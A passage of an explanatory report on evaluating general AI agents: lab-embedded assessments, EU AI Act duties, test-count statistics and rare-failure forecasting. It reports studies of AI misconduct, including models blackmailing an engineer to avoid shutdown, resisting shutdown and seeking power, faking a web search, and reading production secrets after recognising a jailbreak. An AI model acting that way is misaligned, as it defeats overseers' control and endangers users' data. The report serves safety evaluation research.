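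In its first large study under this access, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study included some fifteen interviews and took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one specialist's time. Nobody would need this study to assess an invoice reader, but it gives a sense of how much work one deep question takes when the investigators already have access.

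Such scrutiny can find faults that a reader of a polished report would miss. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report that put the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research at "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report using private material. It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and questions too coarse to be very informative about the risk, and had counted a missing response as a "no" when summarising the answers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's next report, from August. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

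OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

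Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to assess how well OpenAI's assessments detect deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff are allowed to see a handful of models (including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally), the models' raw reasoning, selected internal evaluations, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. If they find a weakness in OpenAI's assessments and OpenAI corrects it, every product built on later models benefits.

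### How much of the labour AI can take over

Specialists would be less scarce if AI systems could do their work, and OpenAI's automated attackers already do some of it. But people can still be needed to sort real failures from false alarms. When Moshood and colleagues tested the claims in two system cards, human reviewers confirmed only 19 of the 312 apparent failures that automatic classifiers had flagged.

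Automation could favour either arrangement. Cheap automated testers could test a thousand narrow services as readily as one base model, which would weaken the argument that scarce labour should be concentrated on one system. But if people still have to decide what to look for and check what the testers find, their judgement becomes the scarce resource, and there is still a case for focusing it on a few widely used models.

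### Whether a model can be safe apart from its use

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model's safety cannot be established in one place, because it depends on who is using the model, for what, and with what other protections around it. A persuasive email written by a model could serve either a marketing campaign or a phishing attack, and what makes it an attack may be a link or attachment that the model never receives. Testing or training the model cannot supply this missing context, so Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed outside the model, for instance in the software that scans incoming email.

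The objection refutes any claim that a tested model is safe for every purpose, but it is much weaker against the claim that some of the work belongs in one place. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves see a use for red-teaming models as an early warning of what attackers will be able to do, and Zero Energy is a test of that kind. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had a particular ability, without finding the model safe or unsafe. Banks, hospitals and software vendors can each take that ability into account.

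The building firm still has to do the rest of the assessment. It cannot learn from a system card whether its agent will pay the right supplier, because that depends on the firm's records, its bank's software and how hurried the manager is. *AI Agent Systems* likewise advises engineers to evaluate an agent "as a system, not a model".

A second objection is that assessing every use of a general system may be too much to ask of its developer. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer (2023) criticised a draft of the European Union's AI Act that would have placed the duties for high-risk systems on the makers of general-purpose ones. A developer would have had to identify and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in every high-risk use its model might have. They thought this practically impossible for such a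 versatile model, and expected it to favour the largest companies because few others could afford to try. They proposed attaching most duties to particular high-risk applications, with a smaller set for all large models and an obligation on developers and deployers to cooperate.

This is a lawyer's version of the earlier argument for intractability. It applies to gathering all the work in one place. The stronger proposal is to gather only the work that every use has in common.

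### How EU law divides the work

The AI Act as adopted makes roughly that division. It places one set of duties on providers of general-purpose models and another on providers of systems with an intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and meet their own obligations. The Act exempts free and open-source models from these two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model falls into this class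 if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Medical device makers have a comparable arrangement for documentation, in which several of them can refer a regulator to one supplier's file on a shared component.

The duties on a system depend on how it is used. A tool that reads invoices carries few duties, but one that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk. Its provider must manage risks throughout the tool's life, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that the tool is accurate enough for its purpose. The model provider's evaluation does not fulfil any of these duties.

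A general agent is hard to fit into the scheme because it may have no particular intended purpose. Suppose the building firm bought its agent for office work and a manager starts using it to rank applicants for a site manager's job. Under the Act, someone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The firm, which has thirty office staff, would then have those duties and may not know it. If it had bought a narrow service for ranking applicants, the vendor would have had them from the start.

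The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026. Most duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as recruitment, they would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which model providers can follow to show that they comply, normally requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to bring in independent outside evaluators. Signatories can skip this for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, typically one that has already gone through the full assessment with acceptable results. The developer must know the reference model well and foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must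 also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks and have no known differences from it that are likely to raise the risk.

These conditions suit a smaller or cheaper version of an assessed model better than a more capable successor. They also depend on benchmarks that can still distinguish between models. Both Astra models have a perfect success rate on Zero Energy, so comparing success rates alone would miss that the newer one cost about two-fifths as much and, by Constantin's figures, took little more than a third of the time.

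### When the shared assessment misses something

If the shared assessment misses a serious flaw, every product built on the model has it. If a hundred purpose-built services each have an independent 5 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw, five will have one on average, and the chance that all hundred do is almost zero. If a hundred products instead share a base model that, thanks to deeper testing, has only a 0.5 percent chance of such a flaw, the average falls to 0.5 flawed products, but there is a 1 in 200 chance that all hundred are flawed.

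Which of these is better depends on what happens when everything fails at once. The building firm could process invoices by hand for a week. A country whose hospitals, banks and police all used the same model would be worse off, and might sensibly accept more small failures to avoid one that affects them all. A single provider can at least fix the flaw centrally once somebody finds it. The comparison also makes separate services look somewhat safer than they are, because models from different vendors may have learned from the same data and share its errors.

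Concentration also makes assessors dependent on the company they are assessing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He said the company could not provide the missing material, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

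Redaction on that scale is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk of misaligned agents inside those companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report noted. The later study dealt with the speed of research, which is closer to a trade secret.

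OpenAI's terms are tighter in other ways. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, can ask for redactions, and does not allow Transluce to publish results on internal-only models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

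Transluce has some protection because it takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, it will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms let readers see where the assessment was limited, but not what it would have found otherwise. The building firm needs no such agreement to test a purpose-built invoice reader, and it can show the results to anyone.

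## How many tests each arrangement needs

If the bookkeeper runs five hundred old invoices through a reader and the reader gets every one right, the firm can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.6 percent of invoices. The same arithmetic applies to a general agent.

Suppose a system fails, meaning that it breaks its specification, on a fraction *p* of requests. Its chance of passing one randomly chosen test is 1 − *p*, and its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester wants *n* to be large enough that a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would have at most a 5 percent chance of getting through. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

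*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole number. A claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes 299 tests without a failure, and a claim of below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. For small rates the answer is close to 3/*p*, so a claim ten times as strong needs ten times as many tests.

The formula assumes the tester draws each test independently and at random from real use. Five hundred invoices from one supplier, or scenarios the tester made up, would not meet this condition. The formula also assumes somebody can tell a pass from a failure, which is easy for an account number but hard for a summary. It does not cover attacks, because attackers do not choose their requests at random.

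A system that fails on 0.1 percent of requests, a tenth of what a 1 percent claim allows, still has only a 74 percent chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure. A tester who decides in advance to allow one failure needs 473 tests to support the same claim.

### A hundred types of office task

Suppose the building firm sorts a year of office work into 100 types of task, each making up 1 percent of requests. To claim a failure rate below 1 percent on each type separately, it needs 299 failure-free tests of each, or 29,900 in all. The total is the same whether one agent does all the work or 100 services do it, so splitting up a known list of tasks saves no tests. Carry-over between types could lower the agent's count, but this calculation leaves that out.

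The firm could instead draw 299 requests from the whole mix and, if the agent handles them all properly, claim that its average failure rate is below 1 percent. This takes a hundredth of the work but supports a much weaker claim than testing each type separately. Suppose the agent always fails when asked to renew the insurance on a van, and that such requests are one of the 100 types. There is then a 5 percent chance that the 299 requests include no insurance renewals, in which case the agent could pass every test. The firm would also have only about three tests of each type, and three passes can rule out only failure rates above 63 percent.

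The firm could take the same shortcut with the combined traffic of 100 services. But few buyers would approve 100 separate products after only three tests each, and approving one agent for 100 jobs that way is no more sensible. An average is good enough only when all failures do about the same harm, as with misfiled emails.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) make a more general case for testing broadly. They argue that averaging accuracy over *n* tasks reduces the estimation error by a factor of about √*n* compared with testing on one, so 100 tasks would give an estimate ten times as precise. This is right for the average over the tasks tested, but their proof fails when they extend it to the average over all the tasks a model might meet. One step includes two estimation errors, one that shrinks with the number of tests per task and one that shrinks only with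 the number of tasks sampled, yet the final formula gives a total smaller than either. If the firm tested each of its 100 types a million times, it would know almost exactly how the agent performs on those types but would still be unsure about the rest.

Even after 29,900 tests, the firm cannot be 95 percent confident about all 100 types together. If every type had a failure rate of exactly 1 percent, each would have a 5 percent chance of passing its 299 tests, and about five of the 100 would pass by luck. To be 95 percent confident about all of them, the firm can divide the 5 percent risk of error equally among the types, allowing 0.05 percent for each. Replacing 0.05 with 0.0005 in the formula gives 757 tests per type and 75,700 in all. The total is again the same for both arrangements, but a firm that buys its services one at a time may never notice the problem, because each vendor's 299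 tests look complete.

The firm should also budget for failures. If the true failure rate is 0.1 percent for every type, 29,900 tests will produce about 30 failures across about 26 types. Somebody has to investigate each failure and then repair the system or test further.

### Tasks that nobody listed

With purpose-built services, the list of 100 types is complete because the services can do nothing else. Staff soon start asking an agent for things that are not on the list. The firm can estimate how much its list leaves out using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

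The firm can use the Good-Turing estimate to find the chance that the next request is of a new type, using only a log of requests. It divides the number of types that occur exactly once by the total number of requests. If 400 types occur once in a log of 10,000 requests, the chance is about 400/10,000, or 4 percent. This works because 400 of the requests have no match in type among the other 9,999, so each of those would have been new if it had arrived last.

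Testing the 400 types as thoroughly as the original 100 would take another 119,600 tests, mostly on types requested only once. Even then, about 4 percent of requests would be of types the firm had never seen. If the agent never failed on a familiar request, the firm could still claim an overall failure rate below 1 percent only if the agent failed on fewer than a quarter of the unfamiliar ones.

The estimate depends on how finely the firm sorts its requests. If "write a letter" counts as one type, new types will be rare, but a single set of 299 tests must cover both thank-you notes and dismissal letters.

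A random sample of real requests includes unlisted tasks in proportion to how often people ask for them, so it can bound the agent's average failure rate without a list of tasks. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can specify an open-ended task space, as long as the firm needs only an average.

OpenAI does this on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used automated graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They argue that sampling from real use largely reduces the problem of coverage to simulating enough conversations and spotting misbehaviour in them.

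The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were often close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was too low by a factor of 21, concerned how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product rather than to changes in what users asked for.

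They also warn that these results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities. The Good-Turing estimate has the same weakness. The 4 percent holds only while staff keep making the same kinds of requests. If an update lets the agent telephone suppliers, the old log will be a poor guide to what staff ask for next.

Narrow services have a smaller version of the problem. An invoice reader receives invoices in new layouts, and the firm can apply the Good-Turing estimate to layouts as well as to tasks. A wrapped service may also receive out-of-scope requests, but the firm can treat them all as one more type, for which the right response is to decline. That takes another 299 tests per service, or 29,900 for 100 wrapped services, which doubles the original total. The firm does not then need to test how well the contract tool answers questions about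 employment law. A purpose-built reader that accepts only scanned invoices does not need these extra tests.

### Testing again after an update

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that fixing a fault in a program can introduce a new one, possibly worse. Most statistical models of the time assumed that the fix worked. They saw no way to restore confidence after a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

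The firm needs 299 new tests when a vendor updates one purpose-built service, and 29,900 when a developer replaces a base model, whether that model runs one agent or 100 wrapped services.

Some of this advantage is only a matter of timing. If each of 100 vendors updates its service once a year, the firm still runs 29,900 tests a year, in batches of 299 about twice a week. But while the firm tests each new version, the other 99 services can keep running, and their earlier test results remain valid. The yearly total also depends on how often updates come. A base model that changes four times a year would require 119,600 tests, while an invoice reader may well go more than a year without retraining.

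Wrapped services keep part of the advantage, because if a vendor rewrites the instructions around one of them, the firm retests only that service. New instructions for the general agent could affect its behaviour on all 100 types.

### Connections between tasks

Separate services often have to pass work to one another. Johnson and Butler wrote in *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper on life-critical systems such as those in airliners, that accurate reliability analysis is tractable only if few components interact and their failures affect one another in simple ways. A hundred components have 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs, and testing each pair 299 times would take 1,480,050 tests. If the components form a chain, each passing its output to the next, there are only 99 links, which need 29,601 tests. An office would probably be closer to the chain. For example, the invoice reader would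 send its output to the payment service but exchange nothing with the service that books site visits.

A general agent also has connections, but inside it. A manager might ask it to check an invoice against a contract and then move the delivery date, which combines three types of task in one request. Any of the 4,950 pairs could come up, and nobody has decided in advance which will. With services, the firm chooses the connections and can inspect what passes along each one, unless it lets the services call one another freely.

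A fixed sequence of jobs takes fewer tests to evaluate as a whole than part by part. Suppose a firm uses ten services to take an order from quotation to payment. If each service fails on just under 1 percent of its inputs, the chain could fail on nearly 10 percent of orders. To show that the chain fails on fewer than 1 percent by testing the services separately, the firm would have to show that each one fails on fewer than 0.1 percent. That takes at least 29,950 tests, and the firm would still be assuming that the handovers cause no failures. Running 299 real orders through the whole chain supports the same claim directly. Separate tests are still useful for finding out which service caused a failure.

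The firm might also hope to save tests by having one service check another. If each misses 1 percent of errors, and they miss them independently, only 0.01 percent will get past both. Showing this directly would take 29,956 tests of the pair. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, warned against simply multiplying the two rates instead. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Two wrapped services on one base model are even less likely to fail independently.

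### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers ran into the limits of this kind of testing long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, between failures. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

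Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the common faults turn up first and the rare ones take ever longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that average in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 units took 70 times that average. They also calculated that someone who has seen a program run for a given time without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give only even odds that it will run as long again. On that evidence alone, an agent that has handled 1,000 requests without a mistake has about a 50 percent chance of handling the next 1,000 without one.

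Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. The doubt then is whether the test set-up and the means of judging the results can be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can show, which depends on the system, the other evidence about it and how much testing somebody will pay for.

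An office agent doesn't need to be as reliable as an airliner, but a failure rate that is harmless for one firm can matter to a developer. A failure that occurs once in 10 million requests would happen about once in 250 years at a firm making 40,000 requests a year, but 100 times a day at a developer handling a billion requests a day. Showing that a failure is rarer than one in 10 million takes about 30 million tests. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for rarer failures.

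Dividing the requests among 100 services with the same failure rate would not reduce the total number of failures. It helps only where a service is incapable of the failure. An invoice reader, for example, cannot explain how to make a poison.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a way to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to occur. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so they estimated the probability *q* of a bad reply to each test query, which can be far too small for a single trial to reveal. They then converted each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *q*). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line at the highest scores. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the score of the worst query in a much larger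 set.

Researchers used 900 requests for help with dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. That margin is wide, but without the forecast they would have known nothing about queries outside the test set.

Another of their experiments closely resembles a set of wrapped services. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into a sales assistant or a health adviser, for example. They used at most 1,000 of these to forecast how likely the model was to choose a harmful option, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, under the worst prompt in a much larger set. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had made the harmful option the more likely choice, which is when a developer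 would most need a forecast. If this holds outside multiple-choice questions, a provider with many thousand wrapped services could estimate how badly the worst one will behave without having to test them all.

Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when real queries differ in kind from the test queries, and their larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones. Later methods reduce the number of samples needed for each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also improves on plain repetition, by directing more of the sampling towards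 half-written replies that look likely to end badly.

These savings apply to one query at a time. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so testers can infer little about one wording from a precise figure for another. All three methods also require testers to decide in advance which behaviour to look for, so they help least with the failures nobody expects from an open-ended agent.

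### What the tests cost to run

*EarlyEval* reports that running the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once cost $715 to $935 in June 2026, depending on the model, or $1.43 to $1.87 a task. Across the five benchmarks it lists, the cost ranged from $0.74 to $12.48 a task. If the building firm's tasks cost as much as those in SWE-bench Verified, its bills for model use would be as follows.

| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Failure-free tests | Running cost |
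|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate over the whole mix below 1 percent | 299 | $430 to $560 |
| Each of 100 types below 1 percent, taken one at a time | 29,900 | $43,000 to $56,000 |
| All 100 types below 1 percent at once | 75,700 | $108,000 to $142,000 |
| Each of 100 types below 0.1 percent, taken one at a time | 299,500 | $428,000 to $560,000 |

An agent can cost more to test than a service even when both need the same number of tests. A service that reads an invoice may call a model once, while an agent doing the same job might also open the email, look up the supplier and check its own work. At the price of the chat-agent tests described earlier, $0.17 for 108 scenarios, 29,900 tests would cost about $47. Having two people judge each one, at the same source's price of $10 a scenario, would cost $299,000, so nearly all the expense of testing simple services is in determining the right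 answers.

Researchers currently run far fewer tests than the table requires. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents (2026)* puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800, and the cost of 242 benchmark runs at about $46,000. The building firm could spend that much testing one agent on 100 types of task. The cost data come from the project behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025)*, which tests agents on web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. The project usually records one attempt at each task.

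Those numbers are often too small even to show which agent is better. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks (2026)* examined seven benchmarks and identified the agents whose higher price appeared to bring higher accuracy. In 27 of the 35 comparisons between one such agent and the next more expensive one, the improvement could have been due to chance. Showing that an agent fails on fewer than 1 percent of tasks is much harder than ranking it.

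The method in *EarlyEval* saves money by stopping a test once the agent's behaviour makes the outcome predictable. On SWE-bench Verified, it removed 26 percent of the steps and changed the measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. That error is acceptable when comparing agents that fail often, but it is too large when the aim is to show that a failure rate is below 1 percent.

### If the assumptions fail

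Real tests are seldom independent. Suppose the firm's 299 invoices come from 20 suppliers, and the reader either can or cannot handle each supplier's layout. The firm then has 20 independent tests, and passing them all shows only that the failure rate is below 14 percent. When related cases tend to pass or fail together, the firm needs more tests, so the counts above are best read as minimums for claims that rest on testing alone.

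An unreliable judge has a similar effect. If it misses half of all failures, 299 apparent passes support a claim that the failure rate is below 2 percent, not below 1 percent. Both problems are likely to be worse for the agent, because its tasks vary more and its results are harder to judge. In practice, the agent would therefore need more tests than the services, rather than the same 29,900, before any allowance for carry-over.

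The 4 percent estimate for new types of task would no longer hold if staff began asking for different things. The agent would still face untested tasks, but the firm would no longer know how many. The figure of 4,950 pairs is a maximum that few offices would approach under either arrangement. The difference between an average and a guarantee for each type does not depend on independence, because a task could fail every time even if the average were exact.

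Purpose-built services also keep their advantage after updates, because it comes from how they are built, not from statistics. A new version of the invoice reader cannot change how a separately trained contract tool marks a clause, unless the contract tool uses the invoice reader's output.

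## Whether a result on one task says anything about another

The figure of 29,900 tests for the building firm's 100 types of task assumes that a result on one type is no evidence about the others. In that case, putting all 100 jobs into one agent saves no tests. If instead the types fall into ten groups of ten, and whatever is true of one type in a group is true of the rest, the firm needs 299 tests of one type in each group, or 2,990 in all. Much of the disagreement over whether generality makes assessment intractable or concentrates it is about where real agents lie between these two figures.

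Evaluators can use a result on one task to predict performance on another mainly when both tasks share a model. They can therefore skip some tests for a general agent, or for narrow services that wrap the same base model, but hardly any for purpose-built services.

Grouping types of task is risky even if it is mostly right. If one in ten of the 90 untested types behaves differently from the type the firm tested in its place, the firm is wrong about nine of them and cannot tell which nine from its 2,990 tests.

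Passing a test is also usually weaker evidence than failing one, and a firm that wants to skip tests has to rely on passes. Suppose testers examine 100 agents on invoices and on contracts. Ten agents fail on invoices, and eight of those ten also fail on contracts. Of the 90 that pass on invoices, nine fail on contracts. In total, 17 of the 100 agents fail on contracts, so an agent with no test results has a 17 percent chance of failing. A failure on invoices raises that chance to 80 percent, while a pass lowers it only to 10 percent.

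### Training that changes behaviour elsewhere

The best evidence that results on one task carry over to another comes from training experiments. If training a model on one kind of task changes its behaviour on a very different kind, something inside the model must affect both, so we may learn about one by testing the other.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a fault in its Claude 4 models, which in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers used three tests that gave a model the opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average.

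They then trained the model on chats in which a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. In the tests, the AI itself faced an ethical dilemma and could act, rather than only having to talk. Even so, misbehaviour on the tests fell to about 1 percent after training on only 3 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer in the training chats to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than before training. Chats on the right subject therefore did little unless the answers were also well reasoned.

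Training on material even less like the tests also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers also found that such improvements survived later rounds of training.

Bad behaviour learned on one task can spread to others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, could make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites several later studies of the effect, including one in which the training data were biographical facts that each looked harmless on its own.

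Fine-tuning a base model to read invoices is unlikely to make it malicious, but could change it in ways that tests on invoices would not reveal. A vendor that does this cannot assume that the base model's earlier results still hold.

Developers already treat some failures as evidence about a model's behaviour in general. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Such evaluations are a small part of what the models do.

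A fix for a fault that works on one test can also work on other tests of that fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The building firm might therefore do better to group its tests by fault than by department. An agent that invents figures in a cost report for one department may also invent clauses in a contract for another.

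### When developers train on the test

The same Anthropic work provides some of the clearest evidence against carry-over. Before trying the advice chats, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the three tests. About 10,000 examples in which the assistant didn't misbehave reduced the misbehavior rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which it also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to 3 percent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens reduced it to 1 percent.

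That equalled the result from the advice chats but took 28 times as much data. The researchers also ran an automated audit for a much wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best in the audit, while training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour there. They saw the same pattern in products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

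A score of 1 percent can therefore mean different things, depending on how the developer achieved it. Assessors need to know whether the developer trained the model on anything resembling their tests. They can seldom learn this from the finished model, which is a good reason to want outside evaluators with access to training records. The building firm can protect its own tests more easily by using invoices it has never shared, because no developer can have trained on them.

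Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful. He writes for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, and says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice chats is consistent with this, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data, and the most obvious one hardly worked even on the tests it imitated. An assessor should therefore not assume that good behaviour has spread widely, although it can.

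### Refusing in words and refusing in action

Most safety tests check whether a model refuses to write harmful text. An office agent can also do harm through tool calls, which are commands that make other software look up a record, change a file or send a payment. Two studies from 2026 examined whether a model that refuses to write harmful text also refuses to make harmful tool calls.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that anyone can download and run, using 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: a plain chat message, a message to a model with tools, and a message to a model with tools that also pressured it to comply. The researchers scored tool calls with 20 fixed rules. A call was unsafe if, for example, it requested protected health data or filled in an approval field with "skip_approval".

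Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available and the prompt applied no special pressure. Judging how well a chat refusal predicts safe tool use also requires the rate for requests that the model had not refused, which can be calculated from the totals that Gupta and colleagues published.

| Model | Unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests it had not refused in chat |
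|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe tool call when it had refused the chat version of the request. The rate was roughly half as high for Llama and Gemma but only a little lower for Qwen. Command R's low rates are not reassuring, because it called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The comparison is also imperfect because the requests in the tool versions mentioned particular tools, so their wording differed from the chat versions.

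Gupta and colleagues then looked inside the models for a cause. Earlier work had found that refusal in chat depends largely on a single pattern of internal activity. This pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe calls. Given one safe and one unsafe case, the strength of the activity ranked them correctly 76 to 86 percent of the time. Restoring the activity to its level in chat eliminated between 13 and 90 percent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. Refusal in chat and safe tool use therefore seem to share a cause, but not one strong enough for a chat test to replace a test of tool use.

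In February, Cartagena and Teixeira (*Mind the GAP*, 2026) ran a similar study on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave each model tools from six regulated fields and tried to get it to misuse them. They scored both the tool calls and the final written reply in each interaction, so they could count cases in which a model refused in its reply but had already made a forbidden call.

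When instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times, and in 211 of those cases (79 percent) it had also made a forbidden tool call. The share for Claude was 7 percent. When instructions stressed safety, the share ranged from 1 percent for Claude to 31 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. Some of these cases may be less alarming than they sound, because the written reply came after the tool calls, so a model could have opened private records, seen what they were, and declined to pass them on. That would still break a rule against opening them.

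Even when a model recognized an attack in writing, it did not always refuse to go along with it. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the prompt was a jailbreak attempt and that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The access controls in this run blocked the calls, which would have succeeded in an office without such controls.

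The models in both studies are well behind today's best, so the rates are a poor guide to how current agents behave. The results are still a reason for assessors to test what an agent does with its tools, even if it has an excellent record of refusing in chat.

### Different fields and different instructions

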